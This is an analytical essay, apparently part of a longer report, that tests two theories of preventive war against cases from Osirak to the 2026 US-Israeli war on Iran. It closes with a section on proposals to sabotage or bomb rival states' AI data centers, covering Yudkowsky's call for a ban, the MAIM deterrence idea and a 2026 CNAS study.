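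"The overall impression is that the material is still there," Grossi said in July, according to Iran International's *IAEA chief says Iran's enriched uranium likely still at nuclear sites* (2026). The IAEA had seen no significant movement of the material before it lost access, and had relied on satellite images since. In November Grossi was more guarded and said the agency could not tell where the material was or what had happened to it. The two statements are compatible if he was describing a probability in July and a legal finding in November, but a government deciding whether to attack has to rely on the probability.

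### Why the United States and Israel attacked again

The United States and Israel attacked Iran again on 28 February 2026. By the Pentagon's estimate, Iran needed at least four more months to recover, so the expected end of the delay cannot explain the date of the attack.

Iran had become weaker in other ways. Its currency collapsed in December, protests spread across the country, and in January security forces killed thousands of protesters. The United States assembled its largest force in the region since the 2003 invasion of Iraq. American and Iranian officials resumed talks on 6 February, and they were still negotiating a proposed settlement in Geneva two days before the attack. Meanwhile, Netanyahu lobbied Trump for a joint operation aimed at Iran's leaders. The first strikes killed the supreme leader, Ali Khamenei.

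American officials gave many reasons for the war, and these changed. Trump said he wanted to overthrow the government, destroy Iran's missiles and navy, stop Iran from supporting armed groups abroad, and keep it from getting a nuclear weapon. He had claimed in his State of the Union address that Iran had restarted the nuclear program he had earlier described as obliterated. In its last report before the war, issued on 27 February, the IAEA said it had found no evidence that Iran was building a weapon but could not confirm that enrichment had stopped.

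Israel's defense minister, Israel Katz, called the attack preemptive. Marco Rubio, the US secretary of state, gave an unusual version of the same argument, saying that the United States had to act first because Israel was going to attack Iran and Iran would respond by hitting American bases. Senator Mark Warner, whom Rubio had briefed before the war, said there was no evidence that Iran had been about to strike first. The Israeli attack that Rubio expected would itself have been preventive, so his argument does not make the war preemptive.

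The nuclear program was a real aim of the war, but it explains only some of the targets. The United States and Israel bombed Natanz on 2 March, and the United States bombed it again on 21 March with bunker-busting bombs. Israel also claimed to have hit a secret underground weapons site. Most of the early strikes targeted leaders, missile forces, ships and security services. On 2 April, five weeks into the war, Trump said he did not care about the enriched uranium because it was so far underground. That would have been an admission of failure if the war's main purpose had been to secure or destroy the uranium.

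A temporary opportunity to topple Iran's government explains the timing better than a shrinking amount of time to stop its nuclear program. Iran was not known to be enriching uranium, its air defenses had failed twice, and its government looked close to collapse. A planner who wanted to topple it had good reason to think the chance might not last. The nuclear program could still have been a reason to want a different government, since a friendlier one might have given up the uranium that bombs could not reach.

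### War, memorandum and deadlock

The attackers suffered far greater losses in the war than in the raid of June 2025. Iran fired missiles and drones at Israel and across the Gulf, hitting American bases, airports, refineries and data centers. It also closed the Strait of Hormuz, and the resulting fuel shortage raised prices worldwide. By November 2026 the Pentagon put its own spending on the war at $48.3 billion.

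Iran had answered the 2025 raid with a salvo that it announced in advance. Trump may have expected a similar response to the attack of 28 February 2026, but if so, he was generalizing from a very different attack. Iran's rulers could lose three plants in June 2025 and stay in power, but in February 2026 the United States killed their leader and called for their overthrow, which left them little to gain from restraint. Olmert, by contrast, had worked hard in 2007 to give Assad a reason not to retaliate.

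A two-week ceasefire took effect on 8 April. Talks in Islamabad failed days later, and the United States began a naval blockade of Iran. On 17 June the two governments signed a memorandum to end the war and lift the blockade. Grossi said that inspectors would reach the enrichment sites under the deal (Euronews, *IAEA chief says inspections of Iran's nuclear sites 'going to happen'*, 2026), but they did not. The two sides disagreed over who would control shipping through the strait, Iran attacked commercial vessels, and the ceasefire collapsed on 8 July.

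Diplomacy at the IAEA was no more successful. On 10 June the board had adopted another resolution, sponsored by the United States, demanding access. The UK government's *Implementation of the NPT Safeguards Agreement in Iran* (2026), a joint statement with its allies, complained in September that Iran had again disregarded the board.

Vice President JD Vance called the war the main reason Trump's party lost control of Congress in November, according to *Vice President Vance leads quiet push for new US-Iran deal* (Aydogan, 2026). By then, Vance had spent two weeks in almost daily contact with mediators, trying to arrange a new ceasefire and a return to nuclear talks.

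He had not succeeded by early December. Ravid (2026), in *Scoop*, reported on 4 December that no direct talks were planned. Iran insisted that the United States first lift sanctions and end the blockade, which American officials described as making concessions just to get a meeting. Trump said he would make no decision about Iran before the new year. Shorouk News reported on 1 December that the United States wanted the nuclear program on the agenda of any first meeting, while Iran wanted the blockade, a general ceasefire and sanctions dealt with beforehand.

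Iran's Revolutionary Guards said two more oil tankers had struck mines in the strait at the end of November. The Times of Israel's *Qatar touts efforts to revive US-Iran talks despite months-long deadlock* (2026) also reports that Katz had just accused Iran of developing chemical weapons, without saying where or how far the work had progressed. Araghchi replied that Israel was trying to draw the United States back into the war.

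### The same choice with less information

A strike can delay a program and still leave the attacker facing the same decision sooner than expected, partly because the attacker can lose the evidence that inspections provide. Regular inspections that find nothing missing give a government grounds to believe that nothing is, but a lack of reports of missing material is much weaker evidence once inspectors have left.

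Say that a government thinks there is a 20 percent chance that Iran is secretly making a bomb. With inspectors in the country, it would have a 90 percent chance of catching such an effort; without them, satellites and spies give it 40 percent. If nobody finds anything, Bayes' rule gives the chance that remains:

- With inspectors: (0.2 × 0.1) / (0.2 × 0.1 + 0.8) = about 2 percent.
- Without inspectors: (0.2 × 0.6) / (0.2 × 0.6 + 0.8) = about 13 percent.

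In the earlier now-or-never example, a strike with a 90 percent chance of success was worthwhile once suspicion passed about 11 percent. The government with inspectors would hold back and the one without them would attack, even if Iran behaved the same way in both cases.

The loss of inspection also counts against attacking, because an attacker that doesn't know where the cylinders are is less likely to hit them. With suspicion at 13 percent, the strike in this example is worthwhile only if its chance of success is above 77 percent. At Isfahan, where the attackers know roughly where the uranium is but cannot reach it by air, the odds are probably well below that. A government that is still suspicious but knows too little to expect a strike to succeed may consider alternatives to another air raid on the plants, such as a ground operation, a blockade or a change of regime.

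The threat of attack gives Iran more reason to keep inspectors out. Its deputy foreign minister, Kazem Gharibabadi, said in November 2026 that the request to inspect the damaged plants was probably meant to measure how well American weapons had worked, Asharq Al-Awsat reported. He had an interest in excusing Iran's refusal, but the concern is plausible, because an inspector's account of which halls survived would help anyone planning another raid. Iran also told the IAEA that it could not resume talks about inspections while Trump kept threatening its nuclear sites, according to the Iranian news agency Mehr.

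The threat of another strike keeps the inspectors out, and their absence makes another strike easier to justify. To break this cycle, Grossi has proposed gradual technical steps that need not wait for a peace settlement. He says the Cairo agreement had dealt with Iran's earlier worries about safety and contamination at the bombed sites, and that Iran now demands a wider political deal. To get the missing information, the United States offered up to $20 million for tips on the nuclear program, according to Open Magazine's *US-Iran Talks Continue as JD Vance Pushes for a New Ceasefire* (2026).

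How much this mechanism contributed to the attack of February 2026 is uncertain. It fits Trump's claim that Iran had restarted its program, which inspectors could have checked, but it does not explain why the United States targeted Iran's leaders. The protests and Netanyahu's lobbying might also have led to war even if inspectors had been counting cylinders at Isfahan every month. Notes from the February meetings would strengthen the case if they showed officials arguing about the missing uranium.

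Inspections can also mislead, as they did in Iraq after 1981. Because Iran openly refuses access, other governments at least know that they lack information about its program. To be of much use, inspections would have to extend beyond the known sites, as they partly did under the 2015 agreement, which covered centrifuge parts.

### Would Iran now build a bomb?

Iranians who favor a bomb can argue that going without one did not protect Iran. Iran belonged to the Non-Proliferation Treaty and let inspectors into its declared plants until 13 June 2025, but Israel bombed the plants anyway. Both wars began while Iran was negotiating with the United States. The 2026 war also killed Khamenei, whose religious ruling against nuclear weapons Iranian officials had long cited as proof of peaceful intent. Some Iranians now openly call for leaving the treaty, which Grossi says would be legal but unwise.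 The Iraqi precedent also supports those who favor a bomb, since Saddam set up a dedicated weapons effort within months of losing his reactor.

Those who argue that the strikes deterred Iran point to how visible and vulnerable its program has become. Eisenstadt points out that the strikes also strengthened the case for nuclear hedging, or keeping the option of a bomb without building one. An Iranian official who proposes rushing to build a weapon has to assume that Israel will find out and that aircraft will strike before the bomb is ready. Iran would have to recover the cylinders, enrich the uranium, convert it to metal and build a device, and discovery at any stage could bring another attack.

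Iran's known behavior since the strikes so far favors Eisenstadt's second possibility. Grossi said in October 2026 that there was no sign of attempts to repair or rebuild the damaged plants, according to Asharq Al-Awsat. Closing the strait may also have reduced Iran's need for a bomb, because the closure proved a powerful way to hurt the United States and its allies. But shipping can find other routes over time, and the threat of closure did not prevent the attack.

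Iran's decision to leave the old plants in ruins is weak evidence that it has given up on enrichment for now, because it would probably do the same if it were building a small plant somewhere else. Iraq left Osirak in ruins while it worked on a bomb in secret. Activity at the Isfahan tunnels would distinguish the two possibilities better, because any quick route to a bomb probably starts with the uranium there. If continued surveillance showed no digging or removal, that would suggest hedging, but it would not settle the question, because the IAEA cannot say whether Iran moved some of the uranium cylinders before the bombing.

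Iran's leaders may also disagree among themselves. Mojtaba Khamenei, the late leader's son, now rules, but the Revolutionary Guards have their own channel to foreign governments. According to Ravid, the Qataris deal mainly with the civilian leadership and the Emiratis with the Guards' commander, Ahmad Vahidi. The Emiratis proposed several times that American officials meet the Guards directly, and Washington declined. If the Guards decide whether Iran builds a bomb, an agreement that only the civilian leaders support might not bind the people making that decision.

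## Which theory fits better when strikes are compared with strikes not made

The strikes of 1981, 2007 and 2025 are not enough to choose between the two theories, because both explain why leaders act and leaders acted in every case. Each time, somebody in authority believed that time to act was running out and that a rival's bomb would be a disaster. That belief supports an explanation only if leaders who decide against a strike hold it less often.

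Suppose that leaders felt they were running out of time before every strike. If they also felt this in a fifth of the cases where they considered a strike and held back, finding it in a new case would multiply the odds of a strike by five. If they felt it in four fifths of those cases, finding it would multiply the odds by only 1.25.

Governments have fairly often considered such strikes without carrying them out. Fuhrmann's *Preventive War and the Spread of Nuclear Programs* describes Egyptian plans to destroy Israel's main nuclear site in 1967 and a Soviet request in the 1970s for American help in attacking a South African plant. It also covers American planning against China and North Korea and Indian planning against Pakistan, three cases with at least some evidence of why the government did not attack.

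### The United States and China, 1963–64

In January 1963, President John F. Kennedy's national security adviser, McGeorge Bundy, told the head of the CIA that Kennedy feared a nuclear-armed China would be "intolerable". Burr and Richelson (2000) found in *Whether to "Strangle the Baby in the Cradle"*, a study of declassified records, that Kennedy wanted to be ready to act unless China gave up its program.

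That July Kennedy told his envoy in Moscow to find out whether the Soviet leader, Nikita Khrushchev, would act against China's program or accept American action. Historians disagree about whether Kennedy had bombing in mind. Khrushchev was not interested and predicted that having the bomb would make China "more restrained". The Pentagon then planned an air attack, and the CIA agreed with Taiwan's government to study commando raids. Kennedy doubted that planes could carry 300 to 500 men so far inland without being shot down. According to Unredacted's *The Possibility of an Accidental Drop on Chinese Nuclear Facilities* (2014), senior officials were interested in working with Moscow to arrange an "accidental" bombing.

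American officials also worried, as Israel later did at Osirak, that a reactor would be off limits to bombing once it was running. In autumn 1963 they directed a Taiwanese spy plane to photograph a suspected reactor at Baotou in infrared to learn whether it was already running, but the attempt failed. Baotou in fact had no reactor. China was making its first bomb from uranium enriched at Lanzhou, a plant that American analysts believed was behind schedule.

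Robert Johnson, a State Department planner, made the most thorough American assessment. In 1963 he concluded that a Chinese bomb would not change "the real relations of power", because the United States could hit China and China could not hit back at American territory. In April 1964 he examined the options for an attack and found that bombers would need too many sorties to destroy the known sites completely, and that there might be undiscovered sites. A successful attack would gain perhaps four or five years, after which China would probably have rebuilt underground. China might also retaliate against Taiwan or American bases.

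By September 1964 satellite photographs showed that China's test site was almost ready. On 15 September President Lyndon Johnson's senior advisers, including Bundy, decided that a Chinese test was preferable to "unprovoked unilateral U.S. military action", and the president agreed. They were still willing to discuss joint action with Moscow, but the Soviet ambassador showed no interest. China tested its bomb on 16 October.

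Declining-power theory predicts this restraint if American leaders accepted Robert Johnson's estimates. Suppose an attack would do the United States 15 units of harm and, by delaying a Chinese bomb, avert 30 percent of the harm the bomb would do. The attack is worth making if the bomb would do 100 units of harm, because it averts 30, but not if the bomb would do 40, because it averts only 12. This holds even if the chance to attack is about to pass.

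The president received a short summary of Robert Johnson's work, but no record shows how much it influenced him. George Rathjens, an arms-control official, disputed the estimates, objecting that the loss of two or three major cities would hurt the United States far more than China. The president was also running for election on a peace platform, which gave him another reason to avoid a war. Burr and Richelson think this affected his decision but can't tell how much.

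Prospect theory fits the case less well. By September a test looked nearly certain, so anyone who still regarded a China without the bomb as normal faced a nearly sure loss. An attack might avoid that loss, at least for a few years. The theory predicts that interest in attacking would grow as the test approached, but it fell among the government's top officials.

A defender of prospect theory could reply that American leaders had adapted to the idea of a nuclear China by then, and some evidence from before the decision supports this. The State Department had been planning since 1961 for the political effects of a Chinese test, and in 1962 it approved a propaganda campaign meant to make Asians react by asking, "What took you so long?" After three years of preparation, officials may have come to see a nuclear China as normal, which would make an attack look like the main source of loss. But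 over the same period they also received lower estimates of the danger, and those alone would explain the restraint.

### The United States and North Korea, 1994

The crisis with North Korea began when IAEA inspectors found irregularities at its nuclear plants, and it grew when North Korea said it would leave the Non-Proliferation Treaty. William Perry, the US defense secretary, later said that he and his colleagues had been "prepared to risk a war" to stop the program. Fuhrmann reports that the United States did not strike partly because it expected the military consequences to be too severe. The Agreed Framework then ended the crisis for a time.

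North Korean artillery could reach Seoul, so even a perfect strike might have started a very destructive war. When a strike could do great harm, diplomacy is worth trying even if it is much less likely to succeed. Suppose a North Korean bomb would do 100 units of harm, and a strike has an 80 percent chance of success now and a 50 percent chance later. If the strike itself does 10 units of harm, striking now is better than waiting unless diplomacy has at least a 50 percent chance of success. If the strike does 60 units of harm, a government whose diplomacy fails would rather live with the bomb than strike late, and a 20 percent chance of a deal is enough to justify waiting.

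Declining-power theory thus explains the restraint fairly easily. Prospect theory could explain it too, if officials saw a war in Korea as the sure loss and diplomacy as the gamble. Perry's remark suggests they were willing to take large risks, but he made it afterward, and even a leader with no particular aversion to losses might have risked a war over a dangerous enough program.

It's unclear whether the United States would have attacked if the talks had failed. The Agreed Framework ended the crisis before President Bill Clinton had to choose between a North Korean bomb and a war, so the case shows only that he preferred a deal to either.

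### India, Israel and Pakistan

India's prime minister, Indira Gandhi, sought to destroy Pakistan's enrichment plant at Kahuta in 1982 and 1984, as did her son and successor, Rajiv Gandhi, in 1986 and 1987. Fuhrmann writes that both wanted a joint operation with Israel and that Indira Gandhi approved a plan, which India dropped at the last minute. According to another account, India instead stopped an Israeli attack.

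India had fought several wars with Pakistan and could expect a strike to become harder as Pakistan's nuclear program advanced, so declining-power theory correctly predicts India's interest in a strike. The theory can also explain why India did not attack. Pakistani officials considered bombing Indian nuclear sites in 1984, so India could have lost its own plants in retaliation. Indian officials also feared that "the international community would condemn us". But nobody outside the Indian government knows how likely it thought a war was, or how much delay it expected from a strike. Without those estimates, a historian can use the theory to explain either decision by assuming that India expected a strike to bring more or less harm.

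Prospect theory predicts that Indian leaders would strike if they saw a Pakistani bomb as a sure loss, and hold back if they saw war as a sure loss. The available evidence does not show which view they held.

Israel was willing to bomb reactors in Iraq and Syria, but Kahuta, in Pakistan, is more than three times as far from Israel as Baghdad, and Pakistan was a less direct threat. Fuhrmann gives a similar reason for Israel's decision not to attack Algeria's nuclear plants. Algeria was unfriendly to Israel, but the two countries had not fought a major war, so an Algerian bomb seemed less threatening than an Iraqi one.

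### Patterns across sixty years

In *Targeting Nuclear Programs in War and Peace* (2010), Fuhrmann and Kreps tested whether such patterns hold more generally. They collected the known cases from 1941 to 2000 in which one state attacked, or seriously considered attacking, the nuclear facilities of another that did not yet have the bomb. Fuhrmann counts more than a dozen attacks since 1941, most of them in wartime. The data include Allied raids on German facilities in the Second World War and strikes during the Iran-Iraq and Gulf wars, according to the political-science site Good Authority.

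States were more likely to attack or consider attacking if they had a history of violent conflict with the target, if the target's government was highly autocratic, or if their foreign policies diverged. Each of these makes a rival's bomb seem more dangerous, so the results support the part of declining-power theory about how much a state stands to lose.

Fuhrmann and Kreps also found that the prospect of retaliation or international condemnation did not deter attacks. This seems to conflict with the cases of China, North Korea and Pakistan, where such fears apparently helped prevent a strike. One possible reason is that these fears matter most in the final decision to strike. A government that plans an attack but drops it for fear of retaliation has still seriously considered one, and an analysis that groups it with the attackers will miss the deterrent effect. Another possible reason is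 that states often most fear the rivals best able to retaliate, which can hide the deterrent effect in the statistics.

The data are less useful for choosing between the two theories. Of the Israeli and American strikes on Iraq, Syria and Iran discussed at the start of this comparison, only Osirak falls within the period the data cover. Histories of conflict and autocratic governments change slowly, so they can help explain why Israel attacked Iraq rather than Algeria, but not why it attacked in June 1981 rather than a year earlier. The data also do not measure how likely leaders privately thought a strike or negotiation was to succeed, or the reference points needed to test prospect theory.

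### What leaders believed before taking office

In *All Options on the Table*, Whitlark (2021) instead compares individual leaders, five American presidents and three Israeli prime ministers who faced nuclear programs in China, North Korea, Iraq, Pakistan and Syria. She argues that only leaders who think the spread of nuclear weapons is destabilizing will consider using force to stop it.

On the blog Page 99 Test (2022), Whitlark says she looks for evidence of leaders' beliefs from before they took office, to avoid inferring those beliefs from the decisions they are supposed to explain. Kennedy, for example, had long worried about accidental nuclear war and feared that one country's bomb would lead others to build their own.

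Kennedy and Lyndon Johnson faced the same Chinese program and had largely the same senior advisers, so comparing them holds much constant. Whitlark attributes the difference between them to Johnson's greater confidence in deterrence. Volpe (2018), in *Article Review 91*, a review of an earlier Whitlark article, suggests instead that Johnson looked at the options Kennedy had ordered and decided it was too late to stop China. If so, the two men could have had the same beliefs and still acted differently, because Kennedy faced the decision a year earlier.

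Volpe also questions how often Whitlark's explanation can apply. He thinks few American leaders have been optimistic about the spread of nuclear weapons, so optimism cannot explain why they so rarely attack. Officials under President George H. W. Bush, for instance, refused to consider force against North Korea because even discussing it might have ruined their diplomacy. Several were very pessimistic about proliferation, including Dick Cheney, who sixteen years later wanted to bomb Syria's reactor.

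The comparison also depends on how cases are classified. In the article, Whitlark counts a leader as considering force if he involves part of the national security apparatus and asks for studies of whether an attack is feasible. She classifies George W. Bush as not having considered force against Syria in 2007, which is hard to reconcile with the options his advisers discussed. Bush wrote in his memoir that the air force could destroy the reactor, "no sweat", but that an unannounced attack would cause "severe blowback". Someone had evidently assessed the mission, even if Bush never formally asked for a study.

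According to Georgia Tech, Whitlark argues that Israeli prime ministers have so much freedom over preventive force that their beliefs strongly influence whether Israel uses it. This fits Begin and Olmert better than Netanyahu in 2011, when, according to Barak, two reluctant ministers denied him a majority.

A leader's beliefs about nuclear weapons are separate from the leader's reference point, since someone who thinks a rival's bomb is very dangerous can still accept it as a fact, and someone who thinks it a minor threat can be unable to accept it. Whitlark's findings mostly support declining-power theory, because they suggest why two leaders facing the same program would expect different amounts of harm from it. But testing prospect theory also requires her method of looking for evidence from before a crisis.

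### The same photographs, and the same prime minister

In 2007 the American and Israeli governments had the same photographs of Syria's reactor, so different evidence cannot explain why only Israel attacked. Recent losses cannot explain it either, since the war in Iraq had hurt Bush politically and the war in Lebanon had hurt Olmert. Prospect theory can therefore explain the two decisions only if the two governments saw the choice differently in some other way.

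Under declining-power theory, several differences could explain the two decisions, including the stakes, the expected retaliation and Bush's confidence that Israel would act. Two decisions are too few to show which of these differences mattered.

The dispute between Olmert and Barak is a better-controlled comparison because they were in the same government and both wanted the reactor destroyed. Their different forecasts are enough to explain the dispute, unless Barak's motive was political, as Olmert suspected.

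Netanyahu led Israel in both 2012 and 2025, and his general view of an Iranian bomb seems to have changed little between those years. The kind of beliefs Whitlark studies can therefore explain why he considered a strike both times, but not why Israel carried one out only in 2025.

This comparison raises a problem for each theory. If a closing window were enough to cause a strike, Israel should have attacked before Iran entered what Barak called the zone of immunity. Declining-power theory can explain Israel's delay only if it also includes the harm expected from retaliation and ministers' belief that a strike would gain little time.

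Prospect theory predicts that leaders who get used to a rival's program become less willing to attack it. By 2025, Israelis had known about Natanz for more than twenty years, but they were more willing to attack than before. If they had never gotten used to it, a defender of the theory would have to explain why ministers refused to risk an attack in 2011.

### Scoring the predictions

The table compares each decision with the earlier predictions. "Fits" means the outcome matches what the theory predicts, given the estimates that leaders or their advisers are known to have made. "Silent" means the evidence needed to test the theory is missing.

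| Decision | Declining-power theory | Prospect theory |
|---|---|---|
| Israel bombs Osirak, 1981 | Fits. Israel delayed while waiting was cheap and struck before the expected start-up. | Silent. No record gives Begin's private odds, and his opponents seem to have shared his reference point. |
| The United States leaves China alone, 1964 | Fits Robert Johnson's estimates. Fails on Kennedy's view that a Chinese bomb was intolerable, if his successor shared it. | Fails if leaders still treated a China without the bomb as normal. Silent on whether they did. |
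| The United States makes a deal with North Korea, 1994 | Fits. A strike looked very costly and a deal was available. | Silent. The deal came before a final choice. |
| India spares Kahuta, 1982–87 | Fits India's interest in a strike. Silent on why it held back, because its estimates are unknown. | Silent. |
| Israel bombs Syria's reactor, 2007 | Fits. Israel expected great harm from a Syrian bomb and mild retaliation. | Fits Olmert's immediate refusal to accept the reactor, but adds little, because the odds were good. |
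| The United States declines to bomb it, 2007 | Fits. The threat was smaller and the expected cost higher. | Fails on recent losses, since Bush became more cautious. |
| Israel does not attack Iran, 2010–12 | Fails on timing. Fits on costs, if ministers expected heavy casualties and a short delay. | Silent. No record shows how likely ministers thought an Iranian bomb was. |
| Israel attacks Iran, June 2025 | Fits. Retaliation looked weaker, and a later strike would achieve less. | Fits on recent losses. Fails on adaptation. |
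| The United States bombs Fordow, June 2025 | Fits. Israel had already reduced the risk. | Silent on how Trump saw the choice. |

Declining-power theory fits better, but the table overstates how well. Governments usually leave most nuclear programs alone, so any theory that predicts restraint whenever a strike seems to have serious drawbacks will often be right. The theory's predictions also depend on estimates of how much harm a bomb would do, how likely a strike is to work, and how much damage retaliation would cause. Where leaders' own estimates are missing, a historian who knows the outcome can easily choose values that make the theory predict it.

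Prospect theory does worse partly because testing it requires evidence of what leaders privately thought, which rarely survives or is still secret. The many cases that lack this evidence shouldn't be counted as failures of the theory. Even its clearest failure, Bush's caution in 2007, may not be one, depending on which option he saw as the sure loss.

### Whether a strike pays, and how much risk to take

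The two theories may apply to different questions. Declining-power theory is about when striking now has better prospects than waiting, and prospect theory is about how good those prospects have to be before a particular leader will act.

In the earlier example of a single strike, a leader who saw the rival's bomb as a sure loss needed about a 36 percent chance of success to justify striking. A leader who maximized expected value needed 50 percent, and one who had accepted the bomb needed about 79 percent. The reference point can therefore change the decision only when the chance of success is between about 36 and 79 percent, since none of the three strikes below that range and all of them strike above it.

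Many of the known cases probably fell outside that range. In 2007 Olmert expected to destroy the reactor without starting a war, so his odds were probably high enough for almost any leader to strike. The chance of ending China's program by bombing it in 1964 was probably too low, since Robert Johnson expected an attack to miss some sites and delay the program by only a few years.

Israel's ministers in 2011 would be a better test. Estimates of how long a strike would delay Iran's nuclear program varied so widely that a minister's willingness to take risks could easily have decided his vote.

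The two theories become hard to tell apart if a leader's reference point affects his estimates. Someone who cannot accept a rival's bomb may persuade himself that a strike will work, and then appear to be acting on good odds. Comparing leaders' estimates with those of the analysts who briefed them could test this. RAND stresses that leaders considering a first strike have to judge both how certain the threat is and how much they gain by acting first. If leaders who struck were consistently more confident than their analysts on both points, loss aversion might have led them to strike by skewing their forecasts.

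### Evidence that would separate them

Bundy's papers from 1964 could be a good test of the two theories because he considered much the same options more than once. In April he complained that a State Department paper understated the political consequences of a Chinese bomb. In September he and the other advisers decided to let China test one. If he still expected the same harm and gave an attack the same odds of success, but had started to write about a nuclear China as a settled fact, that would favor prospect theory. If he had come to accept Robert Johnson's lower estimate of the danger, declining-power theory would be enough to explain the change. He may also have deferred to a president who did not want a war before an election.

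For North Korea, the most useful record would be a plan for what to do if the talks collapsed that estimated casualties and the chances of success, along with Clinton's response. For Pakistan, the most useful record would be the papers from the day India dropped its plan to strike. If officials had just received a higher estimate of Pakistani retaliation, declining-power theory could explain the reversal. If the estimates had not changed but the discussion had moved from the danger of a Pakistani bomb to the certainty of condemnation, that would support prospect theory.

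## Data centers as targets, 2023 to 2026

Israel and the United States bombed buildings because a rival was making, or might soon make, material for a nuclear weapon there. Since 2023 several writers have discussed attacking data centers for similar reasons. No state is known to have bombed one to stop a rival from developing AI, but in March 2026 Iranian drones hit two Amazon data centers during a war that was not about AI.

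### Why AI projects need them

A data center is a building full of networked computers. Developers train an advanced AI model by running calculations for weeks or months on specialized chips called GPUs. Modern War Institute's *Data Center Warfare* describes training clusters of more than 100,000 GPUs and predicts that a single training run could soon need up to a gigawatt of electricity, enough to power a city. Phillips-Robins, Tawil and Winter-Levy (2026), in *The Compute Coalition*, estimate that the largest American technology companies will spend about $670 billion on computing clusters in 2026, or about 2 percent of US GDP. An advanced AI project therefore depends on a few very large, immovable buildings that outsiders can find.

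Some people expect the first state with AGI to gain a lasting advantage, mainly because AGI could do AI research. If AI capability, on some measure, doubles every year, a country that is six months ahead has systems about 1.4 times as capable as its rival's. If automated researchers speed up progress in both countries until capability doubles every month, the same six-month lead makes the leader's systems 64 times as capable. The rival would still be only six months behind, but the leader could do a great deal in that time.

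In *The Free World Must Prevail*, part of his 2024 essay series *Situational Awareness*, the former OpenAI researcher Leopold Aschenbrenner argues that whoever leads on superintelligence, AI far more capable than people, will have a decisive military advantage. By contrast, he argues, a country can fall behind in stealth aircraft or hypersonic missiles without upsetting the military balance.

Research also needs chips, electricity and time for experiments, so capability may never double that fast. *Superpowers and AGI* (2026), a study from the Center for a New American Security, also gives reasons to doubt that AGI would automatically make a state dominant. The state would still have to turn AGI into wealth or military power at a reasonable cost, and that might sometimes fail. In Powell's model, a rival's rise leads to war only if it is large and fast enough, so a smaller or slower gain from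 AGI would weaken the case for attacking.

### Yudkowsky's proposal

In March 2023 the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit, published an open letter asking AI laboratories to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4 for six months. Eliezer Yudkowsky, a co-founder of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, refused to sign because he thought the letter asked for too little. He wrote in Time magazine that month that if anyone built superhuman AI under current conditions, the most likely result was that everyone on Earth would die.

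Yudkowsky called for an indefinite worldwide ban on large training runs, with no exception for governments or militaries. States would shut down the large GPU clusters, track every GPU sold, and limit the computing power anyone could use to train a model, lowering the limit as training methods became more efficient. If a country outside the agreement built a cluster, the others should be willing to destroy it by airstrike. He wanted nuclear-armed states to accept some risk of a nuclear exchange to prevent large training runs, though he did not propose using nuclear weapons.

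This would be a preventive strike, but its rationale differs from that of declining-power theory. Begin feared that Iraq would get a bomb, leaving Israel worse off. Yudkowsky thinks that advanced AI would kill everyone, including the people who built it, so he wants his own country to stop developing it too.

If he is right, states should find it easier to agree on a ban than to settle a dispute over power, because a government that shared his view would not want to build the system even without being threatened. The airstrikes are meant for governments that disagree with him about the danger, or think they can control a system that others can't. Such a government would probably see an attack as an attempt to keep it weak, whatever the attackers said about extinction.

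### Mutual assured AI malfunction

Dan Hendrycks, who directs the Center for AI Safety, proposed MAIM in March 2025 with Eric Schmidt, a former chief executive of Google, and Alexandr Wang, then head of the data company Scale AI. Their proposal does not depend on an international ban. They assume that one state's bid for superintelligence endangers the others, because that state could dominate its rivals if it succeeds, and everyone could suffer if the developers lose control of the system.

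A rival that expects either result has a reason to disable the project before it is finished, which Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang think would be relatively easy. A state considering a bid for dominance should therefore expect sabotage and hold back. The name MAIM is a play on mutual assured destruction, in which each side deters a nuclear attack by threatening to retaliate. Under MAIM, the threat is to stop the project from working, so carrying it out would be a preventive attack rather than a punishment.

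"Superintelligence Strategy", a 2025 paper by Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang, describes a series of increasingly serious steps a state could take against a rival's AI projects. The state would first spy on the projects to learn how far they had advanced. If alarmed, it could turn to covert sabotage, then to open cyberattacks and, as a last resort, to physical attacks on data centers. The paper also recommends that governments make clear in advance what would provoke each response, and that they build large data centers away from cities so that an attack would endanger fewer people. The strategy also includes keeping dangerous AI away from terrorists and using AI to strengthen a country's own economy and military.

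*Crucial Considerations in ASI Deterrence*, from the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, points out that discussions of MAIM often confuse a descriptive claim with a recommendation. The descriptive claim is that states can already sabotage each other's AI projects and would do so if a rival came close to dominance. The recommendation is that governments should make this arrangement more stable and more likely. Someone could accept that China would probably sabotage an American project and still oppose basing policy on such threats. Hendrycks and his co-authors defend both claims.

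The same analysis suggests that Russia might have more reason than China to attack an American project, because Russia, unlike China, cannot compete in AI. This fits declining-power theory, since a state gains something by waiting if it has a good chance of catching up, but can only expect its position to get worse if it has no chance.

Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM) would prevent war only if the threat alone deterred states, and it could fail if states cannot tell a bid for dominance from ordinary AI work.

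### What the CNAS study proposes

CNAS published its study, by Jacob Stokes, on 27 August 2026. Stokes worked on national security in the Obama administration. He assumes that AGI is imminent or already exists and asks what the United States and China would do at four stages: when both are pursuing it, when one is close, when only one has it, and when both do. He doesn't predict whether or when AGI will arrive.

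In his summary, Stokes recommends that the US government "conduct a scenario exercise" to test when and how it might intervene to stop China from developing AGI. He also recommends tracking the inputs AGI would require, raising the subject in talks with China, and preparing to copy or steal the technology if China gets it first. The last recommendation suggests he does not assume that the United States would intervene or that it would succeed.

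The study also discusses possible forms of intervention. TechRadar's *Bomb Chinese data centers to prevent development of AGI* quotes passages on infiltration and cyberattacks, which Stokes thinks might not provoke large-scale retaliation. He calls missile and bomb attacks the "final option" and the most dangerous. Azernews' *Former Obama-era official urges US to prepare extreme measures* quotes his statement that "data centers can be bombed with conventional munitions". According to the South China Morning Post, his options include preventive strikes before China has AGI.

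Stokes lists bombing among the options a president might consider, and he wants officials to work through the decision beforehand. That exercise could just as well convince them that no attack would be worth the risk. Some accounts made his position sound like a call to attack. In TechRadar's headline, Stokes tells the United States to bomb Chinese data centers, and the OECD's AI-generated entry, *US Think Tank Proposes Military Strikes on Chinese AI Data Centers*, calls strikes a "proposal".

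Critics objected to taking the option seriously at all. William Hartung, an arms analyst at the Project On Government Oversight, a Washington nonprofit, called it extremely reckless to attack Chinese data centers over how China might use them. He warned that an attack could start a war between two nuclear powers. TechRadar asked whether China would be equally justified in bombing American data centers, and how anyone would verify that China had AGI.

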